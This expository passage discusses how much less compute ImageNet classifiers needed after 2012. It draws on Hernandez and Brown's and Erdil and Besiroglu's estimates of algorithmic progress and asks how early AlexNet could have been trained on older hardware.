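The compute needed to train a network to a given accuracy fell sharply after 2012, which is easy to forget when judging what was possible earlier. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later designs on ImageNet and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1% in their own version. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months.

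Most of that saving came from needing fewer passes through the photographs. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed 11 times fewer passes but more than twice as many operations in each, so it used 4.3 times fewer operations overall.

The figure of 44 depends partly on training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have lowered the figure to 30. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden steps made many of the later networks look two to four times as efficient.

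If training took 44 times less computation, AlexNet's five and a half days on two GTX 580s would fall to three hours. The two hypothetical cards from 2006 would need about 13 hours instead of 24 days, and the supercomputer of the late 1990s would need about 17 hours. Even the ordinary processor in the Innsbruck group's 2009 computer could have matched AlexNet in about eight days, if it ran at 17% of its peak speed.

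A fair test of whether AlexNet was overdue can use only the methods and tools of the time. Someone who knows the methods of 2019 could conclude that it was ten years overdue, but nobody in 2002 knew those methods, and researchers found many of them by experimenting with networks like AlexNet on ever faster cards. The tools also improved, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that what took several months of work in 2012 now takes a dozen lines of code.

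In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) object to measuring progress at one fixed level of accuracy. Early networks can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so later methods seem to save little. But early networks might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, which makes later methods seem to account for all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of level could change the estimated rate of progress by a factor of about ten.

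They therefore fitted one formula to the published results of many ImageNet systems at once:

accuracy = *f*(*C*) × *f*(*D*), where *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*)

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(photographs)

Accuracy is the share of photographs the network gets right on its first guess, and the formula uses compute and the number of photographs as multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero and the year is 2012, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. One more year of progress adds 0.159 to *C*, as does multiplying compute alone by 2.8.

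Epoch AI's overall estimate is that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months. The range is wide, from 4 to 25 months, and includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Across the whole period, Epoch AI attributes about 45% of the progress on ImageNet to better methods, about 45% to more compute, and about 10% to more data.

A simpler comparison broadly supports this. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists a 2019 network that does about as many operations per photograph as AlexNet. Its top prediction was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet.

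The effect of time on *D* is small and could easily be zero. Later methods got more out of computing power but not clearly more out of each photograph. Someone who took the methods of 2019 back to 2005 might have managed with much slower graphics cards, but would still have wanted a dataset like ImageNet. But all these systems were built for ImageNet, so the formula may not hold for a collection of a few thousand photographs.

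The estimate of nine days on two GTX 275s assumes that somebody in 2009 already had AlexNet's design. If the methods of 2009 were three years less efficient, reaching the same accuracy would have taken about six weeks at Hernandez and Brown's rate of progress, and about four and a half months at Erdil and Besiroglu's. Both figures are extrapolations beyond the data, and progress was probably slower before 2012, when few people were working on such networks. But the lack of rectified linear units would by itself turn nine days into almost two months, at the sixfold slowdown that the Toronto team measured on CIFAR-10.
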